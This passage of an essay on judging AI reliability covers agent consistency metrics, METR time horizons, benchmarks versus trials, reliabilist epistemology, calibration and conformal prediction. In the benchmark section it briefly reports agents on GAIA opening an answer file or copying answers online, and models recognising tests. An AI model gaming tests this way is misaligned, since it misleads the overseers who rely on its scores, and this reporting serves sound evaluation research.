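The metric closest to the two-agent example is outcome consistency. The researchers had to correct their first formula, which gave a task zero unless every run had the same outcome. The new one is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²,

where p is the observed success rate on a task, and the agent's score is the average over tasks. With many runs, the agent that fails any task one time in five scores 0.36, and the agent with fixed failures scores 1.

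An agent that fails every task every time would also score 1 for outcome consistency, which weakens the comparison with accuracy. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now completes it half the time, it has become more useful, but its consistency on that task has dropped from 1 to 0. Some of the slow progress in consistency may therefore come from agents starting to succeed at tasks they used to fail every time. The least accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent with 62.2% accuracy scores 0.69. For someone who depends on one run, pass^k is a better guide because it gives no credit for consistent failure.

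### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, which is usually several times longer than the agent takes.

To find the horizon, METR runs each agent several times on software tasks of known length and fits a curve to the results:

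chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. A model with a 27-hour horizon should still fail about half of similar tasks of that length.

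That half is an average that combines both kinds of failure. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most users with a two-hour task therefore had one that GPT-5 could either do reliably or not do at all, and they couldn't tell which from the horizon.

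METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, which are much shorter. GPT-5's was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and its analysis implies an 80% horizon of just over one hour. The 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon, h, multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β), so the ratio between them depends only on β. Extending the same curve to 99% success would give Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of well under a minute.

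METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Forecasting even rarer failures requires other methods. The curve also fits poorly for short tasks, where models occasionally fail very easy ones. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because the curve could now drop more steeply. These horizons are therefore rough estimates for an engineer with one long task.

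METR's time horizons also depend on which tasks it includes. About 15% of its tasks are public, and without them Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The trend across models is better established than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

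Horizons on everyday work may be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's benchmark with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The ratios are rough because the extrapolations rely on a separate capability index and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for any model.

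### Predicting success on a particular task

A user with one task would rather have its own p_i than an average. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, come closer to this by using METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task is for AI. They borrow item-response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations, which estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. In their main model,

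log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI − β × difficulty of the task.

A task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a person, which family of similar tasks it belongs to, and a component specific to that task. The resulting success curves predicted held-out results better overall than the baseline, a version of METR's curve in which all AI models share one slope.

The estimates show that the time a task takes a human is an uneven predictor of its difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely rises with task length, so a 25-minute task may be little harder for an agent than a 3-minute one. Above that range, difficulty rises steadily again. But if no AI has attempted a task, the part of its difficulty specific to that task is unknown, and the user has to judge by its length and task family.

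An AI model with a higher average score will not necessarily do better on a given task. A more able model would have a better chance on every task if only ability and difficulty mattered, but Nguyen and Fithian found that they needed a further term, because some models do unexpectedly well or badly on particular tasks.

The model with the higher overall score can also be the weaker one for a broad group of tasks, such as programming. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

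Sometimes the reversal occurs between easy and difficult cases of one kind. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the right answer. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of positive findings that are correct with the share of true findings detected. On images where the five split three to two over whether medical devices such as tubes were present, the models scored about 0.76 and the radiologists 0.72. When all five agreed, the radiologists scored 0.98, and Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 were more than 0.22 behind. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 came within 0.02 of the radiologists overall but was 0.35 behind on the images where the five agreed. The overall scores were close because of the doubtful images, on which nobody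 scores well against a majority opinion. A patient whose X-ray was easy to interpret would have been much better off with a radiologist.

### Benchmarks compared with trials

A benchmark is more informative than a trial in one respect, because a tester can restore the starting files and run two models on the same task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses this to count how many tasks improve and how many get worse when the setting changes. Benchmark developers could publish such results for every task, and users could then look up the tasks most like their own.

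In other respects a benchmark is weaker evidence than a medical trial. It usually has no control group, so it measures what a model can do alone, not whether people do better with it than without it. METR times skilled people on many of its tasks, but only to measure how long the tasks take. A benchmark also has no equivalent of a patient's outcome and records only whether an output passed the scorer, which resembles the convenient endpoints that Genin and Grote criticised in medical trials. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

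Test answers can also leak. Princeton's researchers found that agents taking GAIA could open a file containing the answers, and that agents with web access went straight to copies online. Some folder names also revealed the benchmark, a small example of the larger problem of models recognising tests. Because answers can leak, a high score on a public benchmark may include tasks that the model looked up or had seen in training. Leaks do not explain every advantage on public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the tasks that raised its horizon, and METR considered those high scores legitimate.

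Finally, a benchmark's tester chooses the tasks, whereas MASAI enrolled women as they came for screening. METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, which makes them fair tests but unlike most office work. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index.

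Some researchers now compare models using the design of a randomized trial. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Random assignment makes this result better evidence than two benchmark scores of how much the newer model adds to a person's work, but the speed-up is an average over people on a single task.

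## Whether reliability alone justifies believing an output

Trials and benchmarks estimate how often a system is right. A user who knew that rate exactly would still have to decide whether it justified believing the next output. Reliabilists hold that a high enough rate justifies the belief. Their critics think that, to be justified, a belief about one case needs a connection to that case, which a success rate doesn't supply.

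### Process reliabilism and its computational version

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism in the 1970s. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, state it this way:

if S's believing p at time t results from m, then S's belief in p at t is justified.

Here S is a person, p is a statement, and m is a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Eyesight in good light is reliable, unlike guessing. Goldman compares a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from such a machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck.

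On Goldman's theory, a person's belief can be justified even if they don't know that the process behind it is reliable or how it works, which makes the theory attractive for opaque models. Durán and Formanek adapted it to computer simulations, which take too many steps for anyone to check, and called the result computational reliabilism. It keeps Goldman's formula but takes m to be a reliable simulation.

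They also add a demand of their own, that researchers give reasons for thinking the method reliable. They list four sources of such reasons:

- Verification checks that a program correctly computes its mathematical model, and validation compares the results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis checks whether quite different models give the same result, which would then be less likely to come from one model's simplifications.
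- The history of a technique includes its failures as well as its successes.
- Experts judge whether the model and its results make sense.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own. They say each source must also be reliable, and they leave open where this chain of reasons ends. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point using a distinction from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. A reliable process is enough for "animal" knowledge, but "reflective" knowledge also requires reasons for trusting the method.

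Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that if dose-AI is reliable, hospital staff are justified in trusting that a given dose is right, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

Computational reliabilism requires more than a success rate measured on test data. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sorts the signs of reliability into three types: technical performance, grounding in expert knowledge and established science, and acceptance by the relevant communities after debate and further testing. He shows why the second type is needed with a 2016 neural network trained on about 1,850 ID photos to tell convicted or wanted people from everyone else by their faces. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates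 two groups. Durán treats this as being right about 95% of the time, but it is the chance that the network ranks a random photo from one group above a random photo from the other. He argues that the score cannot justify believing that a particular man is a criminal, because the network's categories have no basis in research on crime.

That verdict is plausible but hard to reconcile with Durán's definition of a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. If the network were right 95% of the time, it would meet the definition. Durán can answer that reliability is a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, and that a good score on one collection of photos is weak evidence of that tendency. The scientific background then matters because it helps predict whether the network will keep succeeding.

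*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) describes a study whose model seemed to identify 32 types of cancer from traces of microbes, with 95% to 100% accuracy. But some of the microbes had been reported only in extreme environments, never in humans. A later reanalysis invalidated the result. Much of the supposed microbial DNA was probably human DNA mislabelled in databases. A biologist with this background knowledge could have doubted the outputs while the accuracy still looked excellent.

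### Opaque models and drugs

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to defend opaque models. As Ratti and Zuchowski reconstruct his argument, medical knowledge often shares three features with machine learning. Researchers know that a treatment and recovery go together but not what connects them, they have no developed theory to rely on, and the mechanism is hidden. They deal with all three problems by testing treatments in trials. If trials can justify prescribing a drug with an unknown mechanism, they should also be able to justify using an opaque model.

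The history of medicine gives this argument some force, because treatments based on plausible explanations have often done harm. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to help prevent cancer, but in a trial among people at high risk of lung cancer, those given beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were more likely to develop the disease and to die than those in the comparison group.

Ratti and Zuchowski call the comparison a generative analogy because it suggests a line of research without proving that what works for drugs will work for AI. In their account, a drug trial shows not only whether a molecule helps, but also at what dose, for which patients and for what purpose. They propose similar documentation for AI, covering the conditions under which a system works, its performance (including in subgroups) and its intended use. This information should help a hospital judge whether a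 system that was reliable where its developers tested it will also be reliable in a new setting. But a physician prescribing a drug still has to judge whether a particular patient fits the conditions of the trial, so the analogy doesn't remove the need to judge whether average results apply to a single case.

The analogy with drugs is also weaker for some kinds of AI than for others. Mammography software is fairly close to a drug, because a frozen version of it is fixed, and although its output differs from case to case, a drug's effects also vary from patient to patient. A language model that writes advice is less like a drug, since it may recommend something that nobody has tested. A trial of such a model is closer to a medical licensing exam than to a drug trial, because it tests the adviser as a whole. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult was of this kind, and some of the model's advice was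 still bad.

Updates further weaken the analogy with drugs. A company that alters a drug's molecule has a new drug to test, but software companies routinely alter their models. The Transpara update, for instance, changed which interval cancers received the top score. A trial of the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one.

Another difference favours the model, because a doctor can read an output and reject it before it affects the patient, which she can't do with a tablet the patient has swallowed.

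The difference between a drug and an AI system's diagnosis that matters most for belief is that the diagnosis is a statement about one patient, which is either true or false. A doctor who prescribes aspirin only has to believe that it is worth taking, not that it will cure this headache. Drug trials justify a policy of giving a treatment. Trials of AI can similarly justify a policy of using a system's outputs, but whether a doctor should believe a particular diagnosis is a separate question.

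### The Validation View and the Explanation View

Supporters of the drug analogy tend to hold that a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests required of drugs and devices. Holm (2023) calls this the Validation View in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On the rival Explanation View, she also needs an explanation of why the system produced that output.

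Holm defends the Explanation View by appealing to shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient discuss the evidence and choose a treatment together. He takes an example from Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. An opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removing both breasts first. It lists the likely side effects but gives no reason for ranking this operation above the alternatives. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but Holm thinks she needs more to make an informed choice. He concedes that validation may be enough for decisions that don't call for this kind of discussion.

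The woman needs reasons for having the operation, but they need not be the ones behind the system's recommendation. Her doctor could explain how likely the cancer is to return after each treatment without knowing how the model ranked them. Durán and Jongsma take roughly this position: physicians must be able to explain what the recommended treatments would mean for the patient, not how the algorithm works. This answers Holm only where there is evidence about the treatments' effects. If the recommendation depends on something in the woman's records that no published study covers, her doctor can't give her a reason for it.

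Explanations of single outputs can also mislead. Ghassemi and colleagues, whom Holm quotes, made this objection in 2021 and recommended thorough testing across many different populations instead. A heat map, a common kind of explanation, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. It doesn't show what in those parts mattered, and a doctor will probably assume that the model used the same feature she noticed. Other critics add that the explanation comes from a second, simpler model and may have little to do with how the first model produced the output.

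Holm replies that text could make heat maps clearer and that simplified models can still explain. The ideal gas law, for example, helps people understand how gases behave even though it ignores the size of gas molecules and the forces between them. But scientists trust the law because they have tested where it holds and where it fails, and Holm accepts that an AI explanation would need similar testing. Durán and Jongsma similarly argue that a program that explains an opaque model may itself be opaque, so its users need grounds for trusting it too. The Explanation View therefore also depends on validation, but of the explanations rather than the answers. A later section covers experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors.

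### Lotteries, buses and kinds of process

In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, someone who believes before the draw that her ticket will lose is almost certain to be right. Yet most philosophers deny that she knows it, and many deny that she should believe it outright, since she would then have no reason to keep the ticket. Newspapers misprint winning numbers more often than once in a million times, but when she reads the winning number in one, she does know that she has lost. Knowledge therefore requires more than a low error rate.

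Beliefs based on odds can also lead to a false conclusion when combined. In the Norwegian mammography data, 105,104 examinations received scores from 1 to 9, and 159 of them involved a cancer. A radiologist who believed "no cancer" each time would be right in 99.85% of cases, but if she combined these beliefs, she would falsely believe that none of the women had cancer. A reliabilist can answer that combining 105,104 beliefs into one is an unreliable process, even if each belief comes from a reliable one. The radiologist can also avoid the problem by believing only that each woman's risk is about 0.15%. The track record fully supports that belief if she knows nothing about the woman except the score.

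The difference between relying on odds and relying on a report also matters in law. In a much-discussed example, a bus causes a crash in a city where the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses. If nobody saw the bus, it seems wrong to make the company pay, even though it was probably responsible. But a court might well accept the testimony of a witness who says the bus was blue, even if such witnesses are right only 80% of the time.

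The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson explained this in 1986 by requiring individualized evidence, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the particular fact. The colour of the bus helped cause the witness's testimony, but the company's market share would have been 80% whichever bus had crashed.

An AI output can be either kind of evidence. If a tumour leaves a trace on a mammogram that raises the software's score, the score is connected to that woman's tumour. By contrast, a program that declared every woman healthy would nearly always be right, but its output would be the same whether or not a woman had cancer. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a less obvious case, in which a model seems to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays very well. Its positive and negative training images came from different collections, and it relies partly on differences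 between them, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. No one could tell this from the accuracy figure alone.

An engineer may remember hundreds of harmless commands from an AI agent, but that record would be the same whatever the agent proposed next. Reading the next command gives her evidence about that particular action, if she understands what the command would do.

The reliabilist also has to say which process must be reliable, which philosophers call the generality problem. The process behind any belief can be described in many ways. In the invented hospital, "trusting the software" is a reliable process, but "trusting the software on images from the older machine" is not. A description so narrow that it fits only one case has a success rate of either 0% or 100%, so the belief would be justified exactly when it was true. This resembles the reference class problem,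 but here the choice of group determines whether a belief is justified, not just how probable it is.

Reliabilists sometimes respond by tying reliability to a task. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines a person as justified in accepting a system's output for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task. This rules out some careless comparisons, but it leaves open how narrowly to define the task, since "reading mammograms" and "reading mammograms from the older machine" both qualify. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations matched those of local doctors in only a fraction of cases in South Korea and Denmark. That is a sensible warning, but it doesn't settle how narrowly to define the context. Some reliabilists reply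 that every theory of justification faces a version of this problem, because every theory needs an account of what a belief is based on. They may be right, but the radiologist still has to choose which description of the task to use.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, revise computational reliabilism by arguing that the process behind a belief includes the person as well as the computer. When a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another.

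Under the revision, a radiologist at the invented hospital who accepts every output follows a process that is right 99% of the time. A colleague who sets aside the outputs for images from the older machine follows a different process, and the outputs she accepts are always right. The first radiologist's rate still depends on how the cases are grouped, so the generality problem remains. But the revision explains why that radiologist can't ignore the label and appeal to the software's average.

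### Being right in nearby cases

Someone looks at a stopped clock that shows 8:14, and by chance it is 8:14. Her belief is true, and clocks are usually a good source, but she doesn't know the time. Vandenburgh uses such cases to argue that trusting an AI output requires being in a position to know that it is correct. He relies on the safety condition, proposed by several philosophers, that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been wrong. The belief about the clock fails this condition because she would have been wrong if she had looked a minute later.

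For a model, safety means that the output must also be true in all the similar situations in which the model would have given the same output. Let w be the actual situation, w′ an alternative, and d(w, w′) how different the two are. An output is safe in w if

the output is true in every w′ where d(w, w′) < ε and the model gives the same output,

with ε setting how similar a situation must be to count.

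A Covid detector that mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid may give safe positive results where SARS is very rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct positive results are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS and received the same result. Goldman described a similar case in which a driver passes through an area full of fake barns and happens to look at a real one. The driver's belief that it is a barn is true, but most people would hesitate to call it knowledge.

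Safety doesn't require a model to ignore every irrelevant feature. In Vandenburgh's example, a model must report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant input y, which is either 0 or 1, calculates z = x + 0.3xy, and reports x = 1 if z is greater than 0.5. Since z is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, the model always gives the right answer even though it uses y. An explanation that highlights y would be accurate but might alarm a user for no reason.

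Developers can look for unsafe outputs by changing the input. In one study that Vandenburgh discusses, researchers combined healthy lungs with background features from X-rays of Covid patients, and the models performed worse. This is a harder test than ordinary accuracy because it separates the disease from features that happen to accompany it. But the result is still a rate over altered images, and it doesn't show whether the output for a particular patient is safe.

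A reliabilist can reach the same verdict in the SARS example without the safety condition. In a hospital with many SARS patients, a smaller share of the detector's positive results is correct, so the detector is less reliable there. The two theories can give different verdicts when a model uses a shortcut that nearly always works. For example, a model that identifies gulls by the water behind them may be right about almost every photograph it is given. Under reliabilism, its user is then justified in believing the output. Under the safety condition, she might not be, because the model would also label a warbler over water as a gull. This difference matters in practice because the user may not notice when the shortcut stops working.

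The weak point of the safety condition is its measure of similarity, d. Moving a patient a few centimetres changes many pixels but hardly changes the situation. If a hacker gave a healthy patient an image identical to a sick patient's, the pixels would match but the situations would be very different. Vandenburgh suggests counting an alternative as near if it is probable enough given the model's output. This works for SARS. But if probability were the only measure, winning the lottery would be too improbable to count as near, so a ticket holder would know that she had lost. The user of an opaque model also has little way of checking which alternatives are near, and so whether an output is safe.

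### Objections to believing and objections to acting

The lottery example, the generality problem and the safety condition all concern belief or knowledge, so they don't show that it is wrong to act on a success rate. A radiologist may rightly recall a woman with the highest score even though she thinks the woman probably doesn't have cancer, since only 6% of women with that score in the Norwegian data did. Vandenburgh connects belief and action more closely, because he draws on the view that people should act only on what they know. The recall is compatible with that view if the radiologist is acting on her knowledge that the woman's risk is raised.

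Thomson's requirement applies to actions as well as beliefs, since the court in the bus example has to decide whether the company must pay. It matters most when a decision blames or burdens someone. A patient usually benefits when her doctor acts on the odds, but a defendant kept in jail because people like him often miss their court dates can object that the judge has no evidence about what he himself will do.

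Holm's argument is mainly about action. A doctor could be justified in believing that an operation offers the best chance of survival and still be wrong to arrange it without a proper discussion. Durán and Jongsma agree that justified trust in an output isn't enough to justify acting on it. They describe an algorithm that correctly reports a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Two doctors trust the output and want to be safe, but one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma add that physicians must at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good enough.

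Schmidt and Blatt doubt that belief and action can be separated so clearly. They use a well-known example: a man sees a long queue at his bank on a Friday and remembers that the bank is usually open on Saturdays. If little depends on his deposit, he seems to know that he can come back the next day. If missing the deposit would be disastrous, it seems that he doesn't know and should check, even though his evidence is the same. Philosophers call this effect of the stakes on knowledge pragmatic encroachment. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that a process needs a higher success rate to count as reliable when errors would do more harm. Other philosophers reply that the stakes change what the man should do but not what he knows. On either view, he should check when the stakes are high. A later section discusses how high the threshold for action should be.

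The severity of errors raises a further difficulty for reliabilism. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that a few outrageous errors should lower people's assessment of an algorithm's reliability, however rare they are. Durán (2025) defends reliabilism against him in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. Schmidt and Blatt's higher threshold doesn't fully answer Humphreys, because a success rate still doesn't measure how bad each error is.

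Most users can't assess any of this themselves. Schmidt and Blatt give the example of a police officer using a robot's radiation map in a suspected bomb laboratory. The officer has to know that the map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects and may miss contamination in other forms. Schmidt and Blatt recommend that independent certifiers examine both the machine and the training of its users. Developers would have to give the certifiers a list of the main design choices and foreseeable problems, so even this reliabilist approach needs some transparency. A certificate would give the officer good grounds for trusting the map under the conditions the certificate covers, but the officer would still have to recognise when a room doesn't meet those conditions.

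## Confidence scores for single outputs

A success rate is the same for every output in a group. Many AI systems can instead attach a confidence score to each output, such as 95% for one answer and 45% for the next. A radiologist or an engineer could then check the doubtful outputs and accept the rest. But nobody can test a 95% score on a single case, because the answer is either right or wrong. Researchers test such scores over many cases, so the evidence for trusting any one score is also an average.

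A user can get a confidence score by asking a language model for a percentage, running it repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree, or comparing several separately trained models. Classifiers also produce a score for each possible answer, but *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives two reasons not to read this score as the probability that the answer is right. Training rewards accurate outputs more than accurate probabilities, and the scores have to add up to one across the available answers. For example, a program that reads handwritten zip codes must divide its confidence among ten digits even if the image shows a squashed insect.

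### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the observed frequency, so that answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If c is the confidence and h is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, calibration requires

P(h = 1 given c = v) = v, for every value v that the system uses.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, getting 95% of the 900 familiar ones and 45% of the 100 unfamiliar ones right, for a total of 900 right answers. It is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer 90% confidence, or if it gives 95% to answers on familiar questions and 45% to the rest. Only the varied scores help a user decide which answers to check.

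Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, makes the same point about weather forecasts. If it rains exactly every other day, a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain is calibrated. So is a forecaster who announces 0% or 100% and is never wrong. A test on odd-numbered days alone would reveal the first forecaster's error, because it would rain on all of them or none.

Researchers therefore use other measures alongside calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the average of (c − h)², so lower is better. AUROC, also used for the network that sorted ID photos, is here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. The predictability scores for AI agents combine measures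 like these.

| | 90% for every answer | 95% or 45%, by type of question |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.75 |

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from the confidence a user wants and returns a set of answers large enough to justify it. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a common version and use the example of a doctor predicting how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. To be right with probability at least 1 − α, the method takes these steps:

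1. Train a model on part of the data and hold back n cases.
2. Score each held-back case by how far the model missed. For blood pressure, the score is the distance between the predicted and the actual change. For a diagnosis, it could be one minus the probability that the model gave to the true disease.
3. Put the scores in order and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score.
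4. For a new patient, return every answer that would score q or less. If the model predicts a fall of 12.5 mmHg and q is 2.5, the doctor can tell the patient to expect a fall of 10 to 15.

The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same source as the 99 held-back ones, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true answer. This holds however the data are distributed and however good the model is, although a poor model produces larger sets.

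But the 90% describes a patient drawn at random, not the one in the consulting room. Suppose the ranges contain the truth for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, and for 45% of the rest. Overall coverage is then

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 85.5% + 4.5% = 90%.

The guarantee holds, but the ranges for patients in the smaller group are wrong more than half the time. Barber and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which 95% of a doctor's predictions are correct overall but every prediction for a patient under 25 is wrong.

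Patients would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them, and a theorem shows that such a guarantee is useless unless it rests on assumptions about the data. Let C(x) be the range that a method returns for input x, and Y the true value. Suppose that for every possible distribution of the data, and almost every x,

P(Y is in C(x), given X = x) ≥ 1 − α.

Then the expected length of C(x) is infinite at almost every x, except for inputs with a positive probability of recurring exactly. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. It holds because a finite set of records normally contains nobody with exactly this patient's measurements. Without assumptions, this patient could respond quite differently from people with similar measurements, so only a range that rules out almost nothing can guarantee the required coverage.

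Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the errors fell within one tenth of the patients, they would affect only 5% of that tenth. But the ranges would be extremely wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

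Guarantees closer to the individual therefore need either assumptions or a shorter list of groups. If outcomes change smoothly between similar patients, a method can learn from those patients, and its coverage for each input approaches the target as the data grow. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) also cites a method that gives approximate coverage for individual inputs if the scores follow a mixture of simpler distributions. Barber and colleagues adapt conformal prediction to cover groups of similar patients, with a trade-off that depends on how complex the collection of groups is.

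Even the average guarantee fails when new cases come from a different source. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on San Francisco's roads that meets snow in Boston. They point out that users often cannot detect such a change, and that people most want to know a model's uncertainty in the situations where one occurs.

### Calibration in many groups at once

Calibration can hide unfair treatment within a group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that assigns every member of a disadvantaged community a repayment probability equal to the community's average. The predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole, but they penalise the members who would repay.

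Their remedy, multicalibration, requires a predictor to be approximately calibrated in every group on a chosen list, including groups that overlap. For each group S and each confidence v that the system uses,

the average of h − v, over cases in S with confidence v, is close to 0.

For mammography, the list could include women with earlier surgery, women with dense breasts and women with both. At Johns Hopkins, the same score category meant quite different chances of cancer for women with and without earlier surgery. A system that met the requirement could not give the two groups the same risk in such a case.

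An algorithm can reach this goal by repeated correction. It finds a group and a confidence level where the predictions are too high or too low on average, shifts them, and looks for the next error. Each shift lowers the predictor's squared error, so the process must end. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, and that the corrections need not reduce accuracy. But each group must be reasonably large, and the system must be able to recognise its members from their data before the outcome is known. Accuracy for every possible subgroup would amount to perfect prediction, which a small sample of cases cannot support.

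In practice, the method often improves on simpler corrections. *MCGrad* (2025) reports that its version significantly outperformed Platt scaling, which applies one correction curve to all cases, on 24 of 27 models tested in a production system. For language models, *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses groups such as the topic of a question. If medicine is one of the groups, a user can expect scores that are right on average across medical questions. Scores for questions about one rare disease may still be far too high, unless that disease is also a group.

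### What an individual risk is

Any list of groups is subject to the reference class problem, and Dawid doubts that a person has a single true risk. For example, a student named Karl is about to sit a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the rate at which he fails his other exams, or the rate at which other students fail statistics. Both are reasonable, but they will usually differ because neither uses all the information.

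Dawid also works in the opposite direction, starting with forecasts for individuals and testing them against groups. Suppose two forecasters use the same information and each is calibrated in every subset that can be defined from it. Dawid proved that their forecasts must grow ever closer as the sequence of cases gets longer. This nearly determines each person's risk, but the theorem cannot show that any single forecast is right, because a forecaster could change the numbers for any finite set of people and still pass every test in the long run. It also provides no general way to calculate the right forecasts, and a forecaster with more detailed information would arrive at different ones. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist, though he would still give some trust to a forecaster whose numbers had passed many such tests.

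Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, 2022) agree that individual probabilities are unknowable. A record of rainfall can't distinguish a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain from one where God chose half the days in advance to be rainy. But they show that two parties with the same data can reconcile their models. If the models differ substantially on many people, they predict different average outcomes for some large group. The parties can measure the actual average, correct whichever model is wrong, and repeat. Each correction reduces a model's squared error, so after a limited number of rounds the two models agree on nearly everyone.

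Models that agree on nearly everyone may still disagree on the person whose case is being decided. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, one of the 1% of people on whom the models still disagree. Roth and colleagues can't say what his probability is, but because there are few people like him, an institution can send his case to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours him.

The same reasoning applies to an AI's answer to a factual question. The answer is already right or wrong when the model gives it, so a confidence score of 90% can only mean that about 90% of answers that look similar, given certain information, are right. Two well-tested scoring methods may give the same answer scores of 90% and 60%. That gap gives an overseer good reason to examine the answer more closely. A machine-checkable proof differs from a confidence score because it concerns that answer alone.

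### Declining to answer

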